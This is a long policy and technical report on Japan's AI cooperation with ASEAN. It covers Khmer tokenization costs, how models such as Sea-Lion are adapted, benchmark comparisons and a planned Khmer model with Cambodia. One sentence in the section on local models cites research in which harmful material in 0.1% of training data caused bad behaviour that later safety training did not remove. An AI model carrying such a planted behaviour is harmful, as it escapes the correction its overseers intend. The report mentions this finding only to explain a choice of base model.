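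China's offer combines government programmes with free software. Besides the AI industry centre, the ministers in Hanoi noted a China-ASEAN Digital Academy and endorsed a digital economy plan that runs to 2030, whereas Japan's plans are yearly. Chinese and ASEAN officials are also preparing a guide that matches ASEAN's model contract clauses for data transfers with China's. Japan proposed doing the same for AI codes, so this method gives Japan no particular advantage.

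The free models may matter more than the agreements. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, along with its weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it further. Alibaba releases many of its Qwen models in the same way, and the best models of this kind are now Chinese. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a state-backed programme, released a version of its Sea-Lion model built on Qwen. China therefore gains some influence over the region's AI without any formal agreement between governments.

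This complicates one of Japan's main selling points. Yaita contrasts the "pre-packaged" systems of the United States and China with Japan's "made-to-order" approach, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promises in its outline AI "tailored to each country's needs". The contrast fits the American export programme but not Qwen or DeepSeek, which local developers can tailor themselves. Japan can still help countries that have too few developers to do so.

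South Korea is Japan's closest competitor, because it is also a wealthy American ally with its own technology companies. Its president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed the ASEAN-ROK AI Companionship Initiative in Manila on 16 November 2026 (Yi, 2026, *Lee pledges to expand AI, cultural cooperation with ASEAN*). Takaichi met the same leaders the next day to report on Japan's initiative. Trump was also in Manila on 17 and 18 November (Sato, 2026, *ASEAN Outcomes and Trump's Manila Visit*). ASEAN leaders could hear from all three within three days and did not need to choose between them.

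### Does the region trust Japan more?

Japan has a better reputation in Southeast Asia than other major powers. In the 2026 State of Southeast Asia survey by the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore, 65.6% of respondents trusted Japan. The European Union followed at 55.9%, the United States at 44.0%, China at 39.8% and India at 38.5%, according to Asian Pacific Post's *Southeast Asia Tilts Toward China* (2026). Respondents trusted Japan partly because of its reputation as a responsible power that respects international law. Trust in the United States had fallen from 47.2% a year earlier, and 51.9% of respondents named American leadership under Trump as a top geopolitical concern, according to Kyodo News' *Survey*.

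About 2,000 people from government, business and research answered the survey between 5 January and 20 February 2026, a period that included the Hanoi meeting. They are closer to policy than the general public, so their views are useful here but don't represent Southeast Asians as a whole. Japan also ranked first among only five powers in the section on trust, as ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute's *2026 Survey Report* (2026) explains, and South Korea was not one of them.

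Trusting a partner is also different from considering it important. When respondents ranked ASEAN's partners by strategic relevance, China scored 9.1 out of 11, the United States 8.6 and Japan 7.7, and 55.9% of respondents considered China the most influential economic power. Asked whether ASEAN should align with China or the United States if it had to choose, 52% chose China and 48% the United States, which had led narrowly the previous year. Answers varied widely by country, with 80.1% of respondents in Indonesia choosing China and 76.8% in the Philippines choosing the United States, according to Asian Pacific Post.

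Those divisions make Japan useful to ASEAN as a bloc, since Indonesia and the Philippines can both accept Japan more easily than they could agree on the United States or China. Respondents also preferred Japan and the EU as partners for hedging between the two powers, according to Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia Not Choosing Sides but Options*. Hedging means keeping good relations with several powers so that no single one can dictate terms. CFR's *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026) notes that Southeast Asian elites have preferred Japan for years, although it can't match the United States or China in defence support.

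These answers do not show that respondents think Japanese AI is good. The institute measures trust by asking whether a power will "do the right thing" for global peace, security, prosperity and governance, so a respondent could give Japan the highest rating and still use ChatGPT or DeepSeek at work.

### Would cooperation with Japan give ASEAN a "strategic buffer"?

In an April 2026 commentary for Fulcrum, Tan and Koga argue that cooperation can help Japan and ASEAN avoid the direct effects of the rivalry between the United States and China, "at least temporarily". They say the rivalry is splitting technology into two camps, and that countries that do nothing will depend on models that carry American or Chinese values and assumptions. In their view, Japan and ASEAN cannot replace those models, but can secure "a degree of AI autonomy" by training local people and building AI for local needs.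 Tan and Koga call such solutions "pragmatic albeit suboptimal".

Malaysia felt those effects in 2025. In May, a deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models. The announcement drew attention in Washington, and the Malaysian government distanced itself from it almost at once. In July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export advanced American AI chips, amid American suspicion that some were reaching China through the country.

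Tan and Koga do not explain in detail how a buffer would work. The most plausible mechanism is that a ministry with a model's weights on its own servers, and staff who can retrain it, can keep using the model if the supplier withdraws or changes its terms. The ministry would still need chips, and a model that nobody improves soon falls behind, so the buffer would give the government time to find another supplier, which is roughly what "temporarily" suggests.

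Tan and Koga concede that the projects are "no guarantee of AI autonomy", since they are at an early stage and the technology is moving fast. They also acknowledge that China has worked with Southeast Asia for years through its Digital Silk Road, a programme of technology cooperation and investment abroad. But they argue that some countries may come to depend too heavily on Chinese technology, and that Japan is "potentially a more neutral partner".

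One objection is that Japan itself depends on foreign AI. Its developers rely heavily on American chips, and many of its companies use American models. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Japanese government committed up to 1 trillion yen (about 6.2 billion dollars) over five years to a domestic model, partly to reduce reliance on American and Chinese technology. A consortium called Noetra will develop the model, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). Japan is also an American ally. On 28 October 2025, two days after Takaichi proposed the Co-Creation Initiative, the two countries signed a technology agreement that included promoting exports of American and Japanese AI.

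Japan can be useful to ASEAN countries without being independent itself. It has no dominant model to lock customers into, so it has less power than the United States or China to pressure a government by withdrawing one. It also shares ASEAN's interest in making dependence less risky. These points answer the charge of hypocrisy better than the practical worry, because Japan gives countries another partner but can't yet do much to widen their choice of chips. If Washington restricted chips again, a Cambodian project that ran on American chips would suffer whether Japan or an American company had helped to build it.

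The other objection is that the effort is too small. The Joint Statement has no budget, while American companies are spending billions on data centres and Chinese companies give capable models away. Japan's defenders can answer that size matters less for languages with few speakers. A global company has little commercial reason to collect good Khmer or Lao text, so a small public project could make a noticeable difference. This argument is weaker for Indonesian or Vietnamese, which have many more speakers and attract the large companies anyway.

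ASEAN countries can also combine the offers. The Joint Statement would allow a government to take Japanese help with training and data, start from a Chinese base model and run the result on American chips. For a government that wants several partners, a small Japanese contribution is still worth having if it leaves people who can maintain the system after the project ends.

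## How is an AI model adapted to a language and a culture, and does it work?

Developers usually adapt an AI model to a language by further training someone else's model on text in that language. This helps most with languages the original model handled poorly, such as Burmese and Tamil. However, the best general models still score well above models developed in Southeast Asia on recent tests in the region's languages. The case for local models therefore depends mostly on who can run and change them, and on small languages that large companies neglect.

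### Why models handle Khmer worse than English

Training text is much scarcer in some Southeast Asian languages than in others. In *OpenSeal*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) collected 70.5 million sentences paired with English translations for Indonesian, but only 5.8 million for Khmer and 4.2 million for Lao.

The script causes a separate problem. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Developers build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, by having it merge characters that often occur together in a large sample of text. Most samples are mainly English, so a common English word is usually one token, while many Khmer letters have no token of their own. The tokenizer splits those letters into bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and each Khmer letter takes up three bytes. In an example from *Languages are Modalities* (2025),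 Meta's Llama 3.2 tokenizer split one sentence into 16 tokens in English and 104 in Khmer. Written in Latin letters, the Khmer sentence took 35 tokens, so the script accounts for most of the difference.

To measure the effect, researchers count the tokens in the same text in two languages. *Inherited Weights* (2026) uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, because its translations all have the same content. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) used 1,997 English news sentences and professional translations of them. OpenAI's o200k tokenizer split the English into 51,860 tokens and the Khmer into 3.24 times as many, about 168,000. AI companies generally charge by the token. At two dollars per million tokens, sending a model the English text would cost about 10 cents and the Khmer about 34 cents.

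The same ratio applies to how much text fits in one request. A model that accepts 128,000 tokens per request could take about 4,900 of the English sentences but only about 1,500 of the Khmer ones. Many programs resend the whole conversation with each new message, so long conversations can also reach the limit. If every exchange added text that takes 5,000 tokens in English, a conversation in English would reach the limit at the 26th exchange and the same conversation in Khmer at the 8th.

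The result depends heavily on the tokenizer. The first column of figures comes from Serval, and the second follows from it.

| Tokenizer | Khmer tokens for each English token | Khmer content that fits, compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemma 3 | 2.43 | 41% |
| OpenAI o200k | 3.24 | 31% |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | 6.27 | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 6.46 | 15% |
| Meta Llama 3 | 8.50 | 12% |
| Mistral Tekken | 14.32 | 7% |

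These ratios don't directly determine what a buyer pays, because companies charge different prices per token and their tokenizers also split English differently. Anthropic's newer Claude models, for example, split the same English sentences into about 84,000 tokens. A buyer should therefore compare the price of processing a whole document.

Modern tokenizers are up to 5.7 times as efficient on Khmer as the one OpenAI used for GPT-2, according to *Tokka-Bench* (2026). Smaller languages can fare worse than Khmer. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 19 times as many tokens as English with the GPT-2 and GPT-3 tokenizer.

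A model can answer well in a language that its tokenizer handles poorly. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 tokenizer needs almost seven times as many tokens for Lao as for English, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro needs 2.3 times as many. Yet GPT-5.6 Luna solved 92.8% of school maths problems across eight languages that have little training text, including Lao. A company with enough data and computing power can apparently make up for poor tokenization, although its customers still pay for the extra tokens.

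Developers also have few good tests in these languages. AI Singapore, for example, trained version 3 of its Sea-Lion model on Khmer and Lao. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the model, reports regional scores only for Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, because the team had no proper tests for the smaller languages. Many existing tests are translations from English, so a model can do well on them without any knowledge of Cambodia or Laos.

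### How developers adapt a model

The first decision is which base model to start from. Training one from scratch takes trillions of tokens. OLMo 2, the American model that Nguyen and colleagues turned into OpenSeal, had already been trained on more than four trillion tokens before they added 34.7 billion. For Sea-Lion v3, Ng and colleagues chose Google's Gemma 2 because it had the best scores in several languages. They also chose Meta's Llama 3.1 to check that their method worked on a weaker base model.

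Developers can then add tokens for the new language, but many skip this step. Each new token needs its own numbers inside the model, and the developers have to train those numbers without damaging the rest of the model. The gain can also be small. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Alibaba's Qwen3 tokenizer, French went from needing 1.56 times as many tokens as English to needing 1.43 times as many.

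Keeping the original model's tokenizer can also cause problems. AI Singapore built its newest version of Sea-Lion, described in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), from Nemotron 3, a family of models from the American chip company NVIDIA, and kept NVIDIA's tokenizer. Text in Khmer, Lao and Tamil now takes about five times as many tokens as it did with the previous Sea-Lion tokenizer. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's tokenizer needs about 13 times as many tokens for Khmer as for English, the same ratio as Mistral's. AI Singapore's developers acknowledge that more training text may bring diminishing returns in languages that the tokenizer handles this badly.

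For Sea-Lion v3, Ng and colleagues took training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept a page only if its language label matched the result of an automatic language detector, and they used another program to clean up the text. They tested different mixtures in small trials before settling on 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code. Filtering by language removes pages in the wrong language, but it can't supply text that nobody has put online. A team can also leave a language out, as AI Singapore did with Filipino in the main training text for v4.8.

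The developers then continue training the base model on this text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and a program adjusts its weights after each batch to reduce its errors. The computing is cheap. OpenSeal took 180 hours on eight NVIDIA H200 chips, which Nguyen and colleagues price at under 12,000 dollars. The larger Sea-Lion v4.8 model took 187 hours on 32 of these chips, or about 50,000 dollars at the same rate. These figures leave out salaries, data, failed attempts and the cost of the base model, which its maker paid.

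Nguyen and colleagues also compared kinds of text by training small models on equal amounts of ordinary text, sentences paired with their translations, or both. The model trained only on paired sentences did best overall. It scored 24.1 when translating from English on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, against 12.5 for the model trained only on ordinary text. Paired sentences are direct practice for translation, however, and the two models were less than a point apart on a reasoning test. The researchers did not test cultural knowledge, where translated sentences would probably help least.

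Continued training can also erase skills the base model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Llama 3.1, the base model for Sea-Lion v3, scored 77.0 on a test of following instructions in English. Continued training lowered the score to about 59, even though a quarter of the text was English. The score recovered to 80.4 only after the developers trained the model on millions of example answers and then merged it with other models by combining their weights. One of those models was the original Llama, so some of the recovered skill may have come directly from Meta's model.

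Example answers teach the model to respond to requests rather than just continue a text. Ideally, native speakers write them. Ng and colleagues collected some this way, but other AI models produced most of the Southeast Asian material. Their first round had 9.5 million examples, mainly in English. The second had 7.3 million, of which Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 generated five million in the region's languages.

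Translated and machine-made examples can carry foreign assumptions. A question about filing an American tax return is still about America when translated into Khmer. The problem is harder to see in examples written by models, which tend to reflect the subjects and manners common in the models' training text. Hiring people is the obvious remedy, but it costs much more than computing. Han and colleagues paid professional translators 16 cents a word for maths problems. At that rate, a million words would cost 160,000 dollars, about three times the estimate for continuing the training of the larger Sea-Lion v4.8 model.

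Developers usually then train the model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred one. This made the Llama version of Sea-Lion v3 better at conversation but damaged other skills. Its score for conversation in Indonesian rose from 56.4 to 68.2, while its score for language tasks in Tamil fell from 35.4 to 26.4. The developers merged models again to repair some of the damage.

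AI Singapore trained v4.8 with a different method, called distillation. The model being trained wrote an answer, and a much larger NVIDIA model rated each token and showed which token it would have produced instead. This is faster than asking people to rate answers, but it means the standard for good Burmese comes from an American company's model. The example answers in this stage were split equally among seven Southeast Asian languages, which did not include Khmer or Lao.

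Finally, developers test the result. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) is the region's best-known set of tests, and it covers standard language tasks, chat and instructions, grammar, culture and safety. Native speakers help plan the tests and write the prompts, and the designers avoid machine translation. The set began with Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and AI Singapore has since added Malay and Burmese. For v4.8, AI Singapore ran every model eight times on each question because a model's answers can vary.

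Some of the tests use another AI model to grade the answers, which is risky in languages the grader handles badly. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each answer with hundreds of reference answers to the same question and checking for required keywords. AI models still had to write the reference answers, though, and the quality was poor. In trials with two models, at most an estimated 30% of the Khmer answers were both usable and correct, compared with 68% in Japanese.

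### Language, culture and values

The Joint Statement puts "cultures, values, and languages" in one phrase, but developers need different data and tests for each. A model can write correct Khmer without knowing much about Cambodia, and even a model that knows the country well can give advice that most Cambodians would reject.

*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) separates language from cultural knowledge. For each of its 2,160 test items, a model must decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, a man buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall. The model should reject the conclusion that he bought bedding, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. The researchers took topics from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.2 write the items, removed those that simple programs could solve, and paid 27 native speakers from eight countries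 $17 an hour to check the rest.

Every item exists in English and in a local language. A model that succeeds in English but fails in Khmer has a language problem, while one that fails in both probably lacks the cultural knowledge. Across 17 models, missing knowledge accounted for 8% to 26% of all answers and language problems for 3% to 31%. The 31% came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The average score in local languages was 81.9 out of 100 on the easier items and 70.3 on the harder ones.

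Adaptation improved cultural knowledge, but by very different amounts. On the harder items in local languages, a small Sea-Lion model based on Qwen scored 4.9 points higher than its base model, while the larger Gemma version of Sea-Lion v4 gained only 0.7. On the easier items, Chomphooyod and colleagues raised the unadapted Gemma's score by 2.8 points by telling it to answer as a local and adding a short summary of the topic. Sea-Lion's extra training had added 0.4. The summary partly revealed the answer, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, a ministry could do something similar by connecting a general model to a good library of local documents.

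Even adapted models often do better when they work through English. Han and colleagues asked models to summarise English articles in Southeast Asian languages, either directly or by writing an English summary first and then translating it. Writing in English first raised Sea-Lion v4's score by 4.4 points for languages with little training text and by 1.0 for the region's larger languages. However, a word with no close English equivalent can lose its meaning when a model works through English.

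Values are harder to test because people within a country disagree. Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, turned a year of Indonesian news into 1,834 dilemmas with four possible responses each. They sorted the dilemmas by the five principles of Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology: religion, humanity, unity, democracy and social justice. Five people from a group of 185 Indonesians of varied backgrounds answered each dilemma. Agreement was slight, at 0.17 to 0.19 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. People disagreed most on dilemmas about national unity.

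The researchers then gave the same questions to 50 models. On average, the best models' responses matched those of about half the participants, which the researchers call a substantial misalignment with Indonesian preferences. That seems too harsh, because the participants were so divided. The researchers' adjusted scores imply that even a model that always picked the most popular response would match only about 62% of participants. GPT-5.4 reached 84% of that maximum.

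The results also only weakly support the fear that models carry American or Chinese values. With one of the two prompts, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 both scored 0.51, so neither country's model was clearly closer to Indonesian opinion. But the test used everyday dilemmas from a newspaper, and models from the two countries would probably differ more over Taiwan or the South China Sea.

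Adapting a model to a country requires deciding whose values it should follow. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) defines cultural alignment as reproducing the range of opinion in a population, not just the majority view. This is fairer to minorities but difficult in a chatbot, which normally gives each user one answer at a time. A model that always followed the Indonesian majority would tend to reflect Muslim views on religious questions, even when the user was a Hindu in Bali. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) examines this trade-off between matching a culture and keeping its internal diversity.

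Governments may not want the full range of opinion either. Both papers draw on the World Values Survey, which includes a question on whether it would be good to have a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. A model that accurately reported citizens' answers could embarrass an elected or authoritarian government. Using Pancasila raises a similar problem, because the state chose the five principles even though ordinary Indonesians answered the questions. The most defensible approach is probably for a model to describe the main views in a country and who holds them, although this doesn't help a user who wants a direct recommendation.

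### Are the newest general models already better?

Adaptation mostly works when judged on raw quality. Han and colleagues at Google tested models in twelve Southeast Asian languages. The table shows average scores for the eight with the least training text: Burmese, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay and Sundanese.

| Task | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Sea-Lion v4 27B | Gemma 3 27B, its base |
|---|---|---|---|
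| School maths (% correct) | 96.4 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| Science (% correct) | 86.1 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Questions about a text (0–100) | 81.7 | 74.4 | 73.9 |
| Summaries (0–100) | 36.2 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| Translation (lower is better) | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Google's general model scored highest on every task. Sea-Lion v4 performed almost the same as the Gemma model it started from, which is a more awkward result for local developers. AI Singapore had trained this version on about 500 billion more tokens, according to Nguyen and colleagues, but Gemma 3 was probably already good enough in these languages that more text of the same kind added little.

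Google made both the test and the winning model, so it has an interest in this result. The tasks are translations, mostly from English, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour models trained on translated text. None of the five tasks measures knowledge of local culture.

Loem and colleagues, at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, give more independent evidence. A native speaker wrote 50 Khmer questions on subjects from the Cambodian school curriculum, such as why the Tonle Sap lake changes size between seasons. On a scale where good answers score near 1, Gemini 4 scored 0.88, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.85 and GPT-6 scored 0.84. Four small regional models, including two versions of Sea-Lion v3, scored between 0.28 and 0.35.

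The comparison is uneven because the regional models are older than their competitors and have only seven to nine billion weights, also called parameters. The test uses answers from large general models as references, which may favour similar models. But the native speaker rated a sample of answers without knowing which model had written them, and clearly preferred those from the large models. This speaker was the only rater and an author of the paper, and the test could hardly distinguish the best models from each other. Still, the gap between strong and weak models is too wide for these problems to explain.

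Sea-Lion v4.8 gives the best evidence that adaptation can work. On SEA-HELM, the larger model averaged 63.4 over seven languages, while the NVIDIA model it started from averaged 49.3. Most of the gain came from the languages that NVIDIA's model handled worst.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | Sea-Lion v4.8, 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
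| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |

Guessing earns about zero after the test designers adjust the scores, so the Burmese result is a large improvement but still poor. The smaller v4.8 model gained less, and its average rose only to 51.6. It scored lower on cultural questions in Thai than both NVIDIA models used for comparison.

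AI Singapore developed both this model and SEA-HELM, so it has the same conflict of interest as Google. Its comparison also doesn't show that v4.8 is better than a Gemma model of similar size. Some of the gain may only make up for starting from a base model that was weak in the region's languages.

Low cost is a good reason to choose a small open model, but not necessarily a regional one. Supporters of local models can point out that a small model is cheaper to run, and that a school or clinic may need it to do only one task well rather than get the best score. The smaller Sea-Lion v4.8 saves computing by using only about three billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. But general models also come in small sizes. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.71 on the Khmer test, and anyone can download it. Google's tokenizers also need far fewer tokens for Khmer than the NVIDIA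 one in Sea-Lion v4.8.

Control is a better reason for a local project. An office that runs its own model is protected if a supplier withdraws, and it can keep citizens' data on its own servers. A downloaded general model offers the same control, but changing it takes people who know how to retrain it, and a local project is one way to teach them.

People who have a model's weights still cannot tell from them what data it was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which harmful material in just 0.1% of the training data caused bad behaviour that later safety training did not remove. They therefore based OpenSeal on OLMo 2, whose developers publish their training data. Most other regional models are built on base models from companies that keep this data private.

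The strongest reply is that general models may not work well in the smallest languages. Southeast Asia has more than 1,000 languages, as Hiroaki Kitano, then president of Sony Research, noted in Tuoi Tre News. Han and colleagues covered twelve, an unusually broad range. Even among those twelve, Gemma 3 solved only 69% of maths problems in Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines. Some models mistook the Ilocano word "lawas" ("week") for the Cebuano word for "body" and began writing about health. Nobody has published comparable tests for hundreds of other languages, so nobody knows how well the general models work in them.

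Regional models do not automatically fill this gap. Besides the missing Khmer and Lao examples in v4.8, the Qwen version of Sea-Lion v4 had no continued training in either language, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A developer that wants a high average score has a reason to concentrate on the languages tested. Public money would therefore probably do more good paying for text, recordings and tests in neglected languages than for another model in Indonesian or Thai. A government might resent that foreign companies could use this material too, but speakers of those languages would benefit whichever model they used.

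### Where the base models come from

In a commentary for Fulcrum, Tan and Koga call Sea-Lion, Sahabat-AI and Malaysia's ILMU "sovereign" AI models. At least the first two use foreign technology, so they are not sovereign if the word means free of it.

| Regional model | Base model | Maker of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-Lion v3 | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Meta, Google |
| Sea-Lion v4 | Gemma 3, Qwen 3 | Google, Alibaba |
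| Sea-Lion v4.8 | Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA |
| Sahabat-AI v1 (9B) | Gemma 2 | Google |
| Sailor 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba |
| SeaLLM 3 | Qwen 2 | Alibaba |
| OpenSeal | OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI |

Developers often still depend on other companies' models after downloading the first one. Sea-Lion's developers used Google and Alibaba models to write examples, and an NVIDIA model to correct answers. If those companies stopped releasing open models, Sea-Lion's developers would lose their cheapest way to improve it.

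AI Singapore's project is better described as "sovereign" in a weaker sense, in that no single supplier could have stopped it. Between v3 and v4.8, AI Singapore used base models from four companies in two countries. It could switch because it had its own example answers, its own tests and staff who knew the method. A country that only downloads a finished model has none of these. Cambodia has agreed to develop a Khmer model with Japan, and a well-checked collection of Khmer text would remain useful long after the first base model was out of date.

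## What are Japan and ASEAN countries building together?

By early December 2026, nearly eleven months after the Hanoi meeting, Japan and its ASEAN partners did not appear to have published a language model or training data under the agreement. Japan had signed two documents that mention language models, one with Cambodia and one with Viet Nam. Most of the working AI projects mentioned alongside the agreement are older than it. Japan's clearest commercial success in the region is a mobile network contract in Indonesia.

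### The Khmer language model

Hayashi and Chea Vandeth signed "Joint Minutes" on developing Cambodia's digital economy and society, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). MIC's *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), the white paper's chapter on international policy, lists a Khmer model alongside training AI specialists, Open RAN and cybersecurity. Jiji Press, reporting from Hanoi, described the document more narrowly, as "a memorandum with Cambodia" on a Khmer model.

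Joint minutes record what two governments agreed in talks. Cambodia's Chea Vandeth exchanged an earlier set with Takeaki Matsumoto, then Japan's communications minister, in December 2023, according to MIC's *Results of a meeting between Mr. MATSUMOTO Takeaki* (2023). Japan ran a trial of Open RAN in Cambodia in the next financial year (April 2024 to March 2025). If the Khmer project moves at the same pace, a first trial would start by March 2027, so the lack of results so far doesn't mean it has failed.

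MIC's notice and white paper do not name a developer for the model or give a budget or deadline. Akio Yaita's April feature for Tuoi Tre News calls the Khmer agreement an "initial step" in a joint effort by Japan's government and private sector, so a Japanese company will probably do some of the work. Preferred Networks is an obvious candidate. Its researchers wrote the Khmer test on which Gemini 4 did best, and it already works for Cambodia's central bank. Another candidate is NICT, MIC's own research institute, which runs a network of 107 institutions in ten ASEAN countries and planned to take on projects from Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar in 2026. As far as is known, neither government has publicly linked either candidate to the Khmer model.

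Whoever builds it will need a base model, which could easily be foreign even in a Japanese project. In March 2026, news reports suggested that the Japanese internet company Rakuten had built Rakuten AI 3.0 on a Chinese open model, and critics objected to the lack of transparency. Ikumo Isono and Satoru Kumagai (2026), of Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, describe the episode in a policy brief and blame companies for using the phrase "domestic AI" too casually. They also mention a Japanese alternative, LLM-jp-4, which the National Institute of Informatics released in April 2026 and which performs well in Japanese.

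However, a model's strength in Japanese does not help it much with Khmer. The sensible choice would be the open model that already handles Khmer best. Based on test results so far, that is more likely to be Google's Gemma than a Japanese model.

### Cambodia's earlier work with Singapore

A Japanese language model that covers Khmer would follow at least two others, AI Singapore's Sea-Lion and Alibaba's SeaLLM. Both included Khmer when they were released within days of each other in December 2023 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

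Cambodia also had its own project with Singapore. In January 2025, AI Forum Cambodia signed a memorandum with AI Singapore to develop a Khmer model as part of Sea-Lion, according to The Better Cambodia. William Tjhi, who leads applied research on base models at AI Singapore, said the existing model's Khmer was too weak for advanced instructions. The partners would therefore start by collecting more raw text, for instance by converting PDF documents and transcribing speech.

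The partners' work has not yet helped Khmer much in Sea-Lion itself, given that the model tokenizes Khmer inefficiently and v4.8 lacks Khmer examples. The text they collected may still be valuable, but much remains for a second project to do.

MIC does not mention the Singapore project in its notice or its white paper, so it is unclear whether the two projects will share anything. Singapore's partner in Cambodia is AI Forum Cambodia, while Japan's is the telecommunications ministry, which is better placed to ask other ministries for laws, school textbooks and recordings. If Japan and Cambodia published that material under an open licence, AI Singapore and Google could also train on it. If they kept it for one Japanese contractor, the two projects would duplicate the work of scanning the same PDFs.

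VietnamPlus' *ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development*, summarizing Tan and Koga's commentary, calls the Khmer agreement "modest in scale" but an important step for a country that may lack the resources to build a model alone. The point about resources is fair for people and well-checked text but less convincing for computing, since Nguyen and colleagues adapted OpenSeal to Southeast Asian languages for under $12,000 in chip time.

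### Other languages

After the Hanoi meeting, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) promised cooperation on language models "in each ASEAN member state". MIC's summer 2026 white paper describes its bilateral work with six of the eleven members but mentions language models for only two, Cambodia and Viet Nam.

Hayashi and Vu Hai Quan, Viet Nam's new Minister of Science and Technology, signed the agreement between their countries on 2 May 2026. It covers language models, AI governance, Open RAN, connected devices, and exchanges between companies and universities. The ministers took the Joint Statement into account when they signed, according to MIC's *Signing of Memorandum of Cooperation* (2026). This is the clearest sign that the statement influenced a later agreement, although MIC already had a memorandum with Viet Nam's former communications ministry and would probably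 have renewed it anyway.

MIC's announcement does not commit Japan and Vietnam to building a particular model. A joint workshop in Quang Ninh in late October covered how to turn international principles of AI governance into practical measures, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam, Japan step up cooperation on safe, trusted AI* (2026). Governance is a reasonable starting point, since the Vietnamese language attracts the large AI companies anyway.

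Japanese companies were working on Southeast Asian languages well before the Joint Statement. In September 2024, Sony Research signed a memorandum with AI Singapore on joint research. Sony was to test AI Singapore's Sea-Lion model and give feedback on languages used in Southeast Asia and India, particularly Tamil, according to Tuoi Tre News. AI Singapore remained the model's developer, but Sony's testing is useful because developers have few good tests in these languages.

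The Star reported in July 2024 that Elyza, a Tokyo company owned by the telecommunications group KDDI, was developing a Thai language model that it wanted to use to match Japanese businesses with Thai ones. Neither company needed a ministerial agreement to start, and both chose languages with commercial demand. Khmer has little such demand, so the case for public funding is stronger in Cambodia.

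### Health, business and banking

Japan and ASEAN countries have made more progress in applied AI, where developers build tools for specific jobs. The best-documented projects all began before the Joint Statement, and before Takaichi proposed the Co-Creation Initiative in October 2025.

| Project | Partners | Start | Stage reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue prediction, Thailand | Kao, with support from Japan's economy ministry (METI) | 2022 | Model in development |
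| Business matching, Thailand and Japan | Kokopelli, METI, Thailand's small-business office | June 2025 | Service open |
| Bank liquidity forecasts, Cambodia | Preferred Networks, JICA, National Bank of Cambodia | September 2025 | Trial |

Kao, a maker of soap and insect repellent, is developing a model to predict how mosquitoes will spread viruses such as dengue. A METI programme for joint digital projects with Southeast Asia chose the project in 2022. Tuoi Tre News reported in April 2026 that Kao's researchers travel around Thailand catching mosquitoes. The article gives no figures on how well the model predicts outbreaks, which a Thai health official would need before acting on a forecast.

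Kokopelli's service helps small Japanese and Thai companies find each other and negotiate through automatically translated chat. Human coordinators who know both countries' business customs support the companies. The service is the only one of the three that depends much on local language, and a better Thai model from any developer would improve it directly.

In Cambodia, Preferred Networks is developing a model to forecast liquidity in riel, roughly the amount of local currency available in the banking system. Cambodians use US dollars for much of their business, which limits what the central bank can do with interest rates. According to Preferred Networks' *PFN Tests AI-Based Liquidity Forecasting* (2026), the forecasts are meant to help promote the riel and support an independent monetary policy. The company announced the trial eleven days after the Hanoi meeting, but the work had begun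 in September 2025, before the agreement.

MIC has also been promoting AI-assisted endoscopy in Southeast and South Asia since the 2020 financial year. During his January trip, Hayashi visited a hospital in Viet Nam that was testing AI to help doctors interpret medical images. The hospital may be part of that programme.

The three projects in the table belong to METI and JICA, not to MIC, which proposed the Joint Statement. METI and JICA have their own programmes, partners and money, and can keep choosing projects independently of the digital ministers. The Joint Statement can therefore be given only limited credit, even for future projects of this kind.

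The research that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications scheduled for 2026 is mostly small and not specifically about AI. It includes a monitoring system for poultry farms in Malaysia and a study in the Philippines of robust networks and remote care for pregnant women and newborns. The poultry project might count as the "co-creation of AI solutions" if it used AI to interpret the sensor readings.

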